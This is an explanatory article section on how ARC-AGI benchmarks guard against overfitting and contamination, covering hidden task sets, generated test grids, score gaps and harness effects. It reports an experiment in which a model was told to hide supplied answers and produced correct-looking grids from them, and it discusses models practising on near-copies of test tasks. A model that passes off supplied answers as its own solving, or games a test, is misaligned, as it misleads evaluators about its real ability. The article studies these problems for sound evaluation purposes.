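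A solver can try to reject bad programs before the test. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) built a system that evolves programs in a special-purpose language without a neural network. They call a task "fitted" when a program reproduces every demonstration and "solved" only when the test outputs are also right. When the system finds a program that fits, it spends its remaining time looking for shorter ones.

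The system also checks for rules that serve a single demonstration. For each demonstration, it finds colours that occur in no other demonstration input, removes the parts of the program that select objects or set conditions by those colours, and runs the rest on all the demonstrations. If the program no longer fits, it gets a penalty that outweighs any advantage in length. Like a test on a hidden pair, this check is meant to catch a branch written for one example, but it uses only visible pairs. It can also penalise a correct program if the true rule depends on a rare colour.

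Unsound reasoning can also produce a correct grid. Nguyen and Trinh had a language model check 1,144 solutions that reached the correct grid, after automatic filters had removed repetitive solutions and those containing admissions of guessing. The model rejected 16 (1.4%), including seven with contradictions and one with an unjustified rule. The rate is low, but the checker was a language model and was assessing the quality of the reasoning. It might well have accepted a clear and consistent argument for a rule the task's designer never intended.

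In another experiment, the researchers gave a second model the known answers to 16 previously unsolved inputs and told it never to mention them. The model produced the right grid for eight, and its reasoning for all eight referred to the supplied answer. A grader who saw only the grids would have counted all eight as successes, with no way to tell where the answers came from.

### More grids for the same rule

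The obvious remedy for a weak single test is more grids. Michael Hodel's RE-ARC makes this possible for the 400 training tasks of the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. As Nguyen and Trinh describe it, RE-ARC has a handwritten generator for each task, which produces unlimited new pairs under the task's rule, and a separate program that verifies them. A grader could run a submitted program on 60 fresh grids, enough to bound the program's error rate on the generator's grids at 5%.

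Checking a program on generated pairs would be a much stronger test than checking one grid, but ARC solvers submit only grids, not programs. The error rate would also apply only to the kinds of inputs the generator produces, which may never include a twist like the walls in the water task. And the 400 rules are public, so a solver may have trained on them. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, used RE-ARC as training data.

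Favole and colleagues describe ConceptARC, a related benchmark, as 16 groups of ten tasks, where each group concentrates on one concept, such as counting or completing a shape. Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. A solver that passes three random grids could still have an error rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The ten tasks in a group are a stronger check, because a solver that has misunderstood the concept is likely to fail at least one of them.

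Nguyen and Trinh instead tried to choose pairs that rule out specific wrong answers. They generated 12,000 rules in a small programming language, along with 95,993 tasks, each with five demonstration pairs and one test pair. For each task, the generator compared the true rule with up to eight similar rules from the collection and with every variant that differs in one element of the program. It accepted the task only if each of these competitors was wrong on at least two of the six pairs and none of the 12 shortcut solvers could solve the test.

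The tasks are fair because each competitor must fail on two pairs. If a competitor failed on only one pair and that pair became the test, it would fit all five demonstrations, and the solver would have no evidence against it. With two failures, at least one is always among the demonstrations. About 71% of the rules that reached this stage yielded a valid task. The guarantee covers only the listed competitors, and nobody tested whether people can solve the tasks. ARC Prize's human testing shows that people can find the intended rule, but it doesn't reveal which other rules also fit.

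### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A correct answer to a public task doesn't show whether the solver worked out the rule or its developers had already seen the answer, however good the test grid is. The benchmark's organisers therefore keep some tasks private. The table gives the set sizes reported by Favole and colleagues.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 |
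| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 |
| Private | 100 | 120 |

Chollet and colleagues list 400 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, taken over from ARC-AGI-1, but Nguyen and Trinh, who trained on the published files, count 1,000, as does Land. Nguyen and Trinh also found that 767 of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks reappear among those 1,000. Another six reappear in the public evaluation set, each with one more demonstration. Training a solver on all of ARC-AGI-1's public tasks therefore exposes it to one in twenty of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks.

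The semi-private and private sets differ in who can see the tasks during a test. Testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to the company's servers, and ARC Prize uses only the semi-private set for this. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks carry some risk of leakage. Each request contains the demonstrations and the test input but not the correct output, so a company that kept the requests would still have to solve the tasks before it could train on the answers.

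ARC Prize can reduce the risk by asking the company not to store the requests, but this may change the system under test. When ARC Prize ran Land's system, it used a mode in which OpenAI retains no data. That mode also disabled the tools the model used to run and correct its programs, so the system had to write each program in one go.

The private set never goes to an outside company. In the annual contest, contestants submit their solver, which runs for at most twelve hours on four graphics processors without internet access. One run covers both hidden sets. Semi-private scores appear on the leaderboard during the contest, and private scores decide the final ranking. The contest thus applies the arrangement of two hidden sets described earlier to whole tasks.

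### Repeated use of the same private tasks

A private set can lose some of its value even if nobody sees a task, because developers keep the methods that score well on it. ARC-AGI-1 faced this risk for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four contests on that benchmark, in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Favole and colleagues, the organisers held back 200 tasks and did not split them into the semi-private and private sets until 2024, which implies that the contests drew on the same pool. The winning score on private tasks rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024.

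Much of that rise clearly came from a change in method. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of handwritten operations, while the leading solvers of 2024 retrained a neural network on each task's demonstrations before answering. Some of the rise may also reflect repeated selection on the same tasks, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much. Measuring that would require a second private set that no earlier contest had used.

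The 2025 contest used the new ARC-AGI-2 tasks and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the semi-private tasks, which shows how intensively one team can use a hidden set. Even identical runs gave different scores, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points for their smallest model. Across 22 runs of nearly the same version of that model, the average score was 31.72% and the best was 34.44%. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the model's score by almost three points, even if the team had learned nothing about the tasks. Nguyen and Trinh had no private scores when they wrote, so the private set was still an unused check on their solvers.

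### Reading a gap between public and private scores

Developers often compare public and private scores to check whether they have overfitted. Land used the public evaluation tasks to adjust his system's mix of models and the settings of its judges. The system scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set, and he takes the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting.

The gap alone shows very little either way. If each set is a random draw of 120 tasks from one large pool, a score near 75% has a standard error of

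√(0.75 × 0.25 / 120) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and the observed gap is 3.2. A 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −8 to +14 points. The system may not have overfitted at all, or it may have lost more than ten points on unfamiliar tasks. For a gap of 3.2 points to amount to two standard errors, each set would need about 1,500 tasks.

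The two runs also took place under different conditions. Besides the missing tools, Land mentions that OpenAI's service was unstable during the semi-private run and many requests failed. Both problems would lower the semi-private score even if the system were not overfitted. Land also points to the system's 94.5% score on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks. He calls that run a fully blind evaluation, but he designed the system using ARC-AGI-2's training set, which contains most of ARC-AGI-1's public tasks. He had not seen the semi-private tasks, so he cannot have tuned the system on them, though the companies whose models he used may have trained on ARC data.

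A near-zero gap between public and semi-private scores can also mislead. A model fine-tuned by Nguyen and Trinh scored about 44.5% on the public evaluation tasks and 44.03% on the semi-private ones, under similar but not identical limits on thinking. The model had trained on correct solutions to 61 of the 120 public tasks, so its public score was contaminated. It scored 42.5% on 30 public tasks held out of its training, but with so few tasks, the standard error is about 9 points.

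### Overfitting without a leaked task

Chollet and colleagues argue that private tasks no longer offer the protection they once did, because they resemble the public ones too closely. A company can have a model invent thousands of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After enough repetition, few private tasks differ much from one the model has practised. This works even if no private task leaks. The synthesizers trained on Karel programs, described earlier, had a similar weakness, which hidden grids from the same generator could not reveal.

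The foundation's main evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as digits, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC data. The test doesn't show how much this exposure raised the score, because the colour code is public and knowing it doesn't solve any task. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the effect or tell whether the exposure was intentional.

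Experiments on small open models suggest that extra practice tasks do not always help. NVARC's grid model had already trained on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. When Nguyen and Trinh trained it further on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, its average semi-private score rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. None of the models that also trained on their own synthetic tasks scored higher. However, those synthetic tasks look quite different from ARC, with larger inputs and colours whose roles change from pair to pair, so the result is weak evidence of what a large company could achieve with closer imitations and much more computing power.

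Whether this kind of practice invalidates a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. A model that solves unseen private tasks can solve tasks of that type. But if it has practised on a million similar tasks, it has not shown the efficient learning from little experience that Chollet wanted to measure.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize addressed this problem in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, by deliberately making the private tasks unlike the public ones. The benchmark has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public environments only demonstrate the format. They are easier than the hidden ones and lack many of their mechanisms. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, and developers used the public tasks for training.

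The tasks are also now interactive environments instead of input–output pairs. Each environment is a small turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells with up to 16 colours. An agent presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, sees how the grid changes, and has to discover both the rules and the goal without instructions. Because what the agent sees depends on what it does, a grader cannot show half of the examples and hide the rest, and can only hide whole environments.

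The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number needed by people playing the same environment for the first time. For each completed level, the grader divides the human number by the agent's and squares the result, with a cap for agents that beat the human number. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the level earns 1%. This penalises an agent that finds the solution by trying everything. The developers also tested whether random play could win, with a limit of one success in 10,000 attempts per level, though they tolerated some lucky wins on the easy opening levels. This test has the same purpose as checking that a default answer fails the hidden pairs.

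To show why public scores are uninformative on this benchmark, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public environments by replaying recorded human games. The program works as a lookup table and has no recordings to replay in private environments. The foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard.

A less obvious form of overfitting involves the harness, the code that manages a model's memory, tools and instructions. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses with access to three public environments, then tested the harnesses on the other public environments. In a variant of one environment, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another environment, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Neither environment was among the three that the researchers had seen, so the benefit carried over to one new environment but not to another.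 ARC Prize draws a broader conclusion, that success on known environments does not carry over to new ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the official leaderboard tested every model with the same short prompt and no harness. The best score on the semi-private set was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, although people had solved every environment. Scores have risen quickly since then. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported 30.16% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness.

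The next table lists these results alongside the ARC-AGI-2 scores above. All of them come from hidden tasks, but the conditions vary too much to rank them together.

| Date | Hidden set | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 private | NVARC | 24.03% | Contest computer, no internet |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Land's system | 72.9% | Commercial models, $38.99 per task |
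| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Nguyen and Trinh's best run | 56.67% | Contest computer, no internet |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 semi-private | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Common prompt, no harness |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 semi-private | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 semi-private | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 semi-private | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's context management |

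ARC Prize uses the Standard figure for comparisons with other models. The two Astra scores appeared on the same day and differ by 37 points. Sampling error on 55 environments is at most about 7 points, so the harness accounts for most of the difference.
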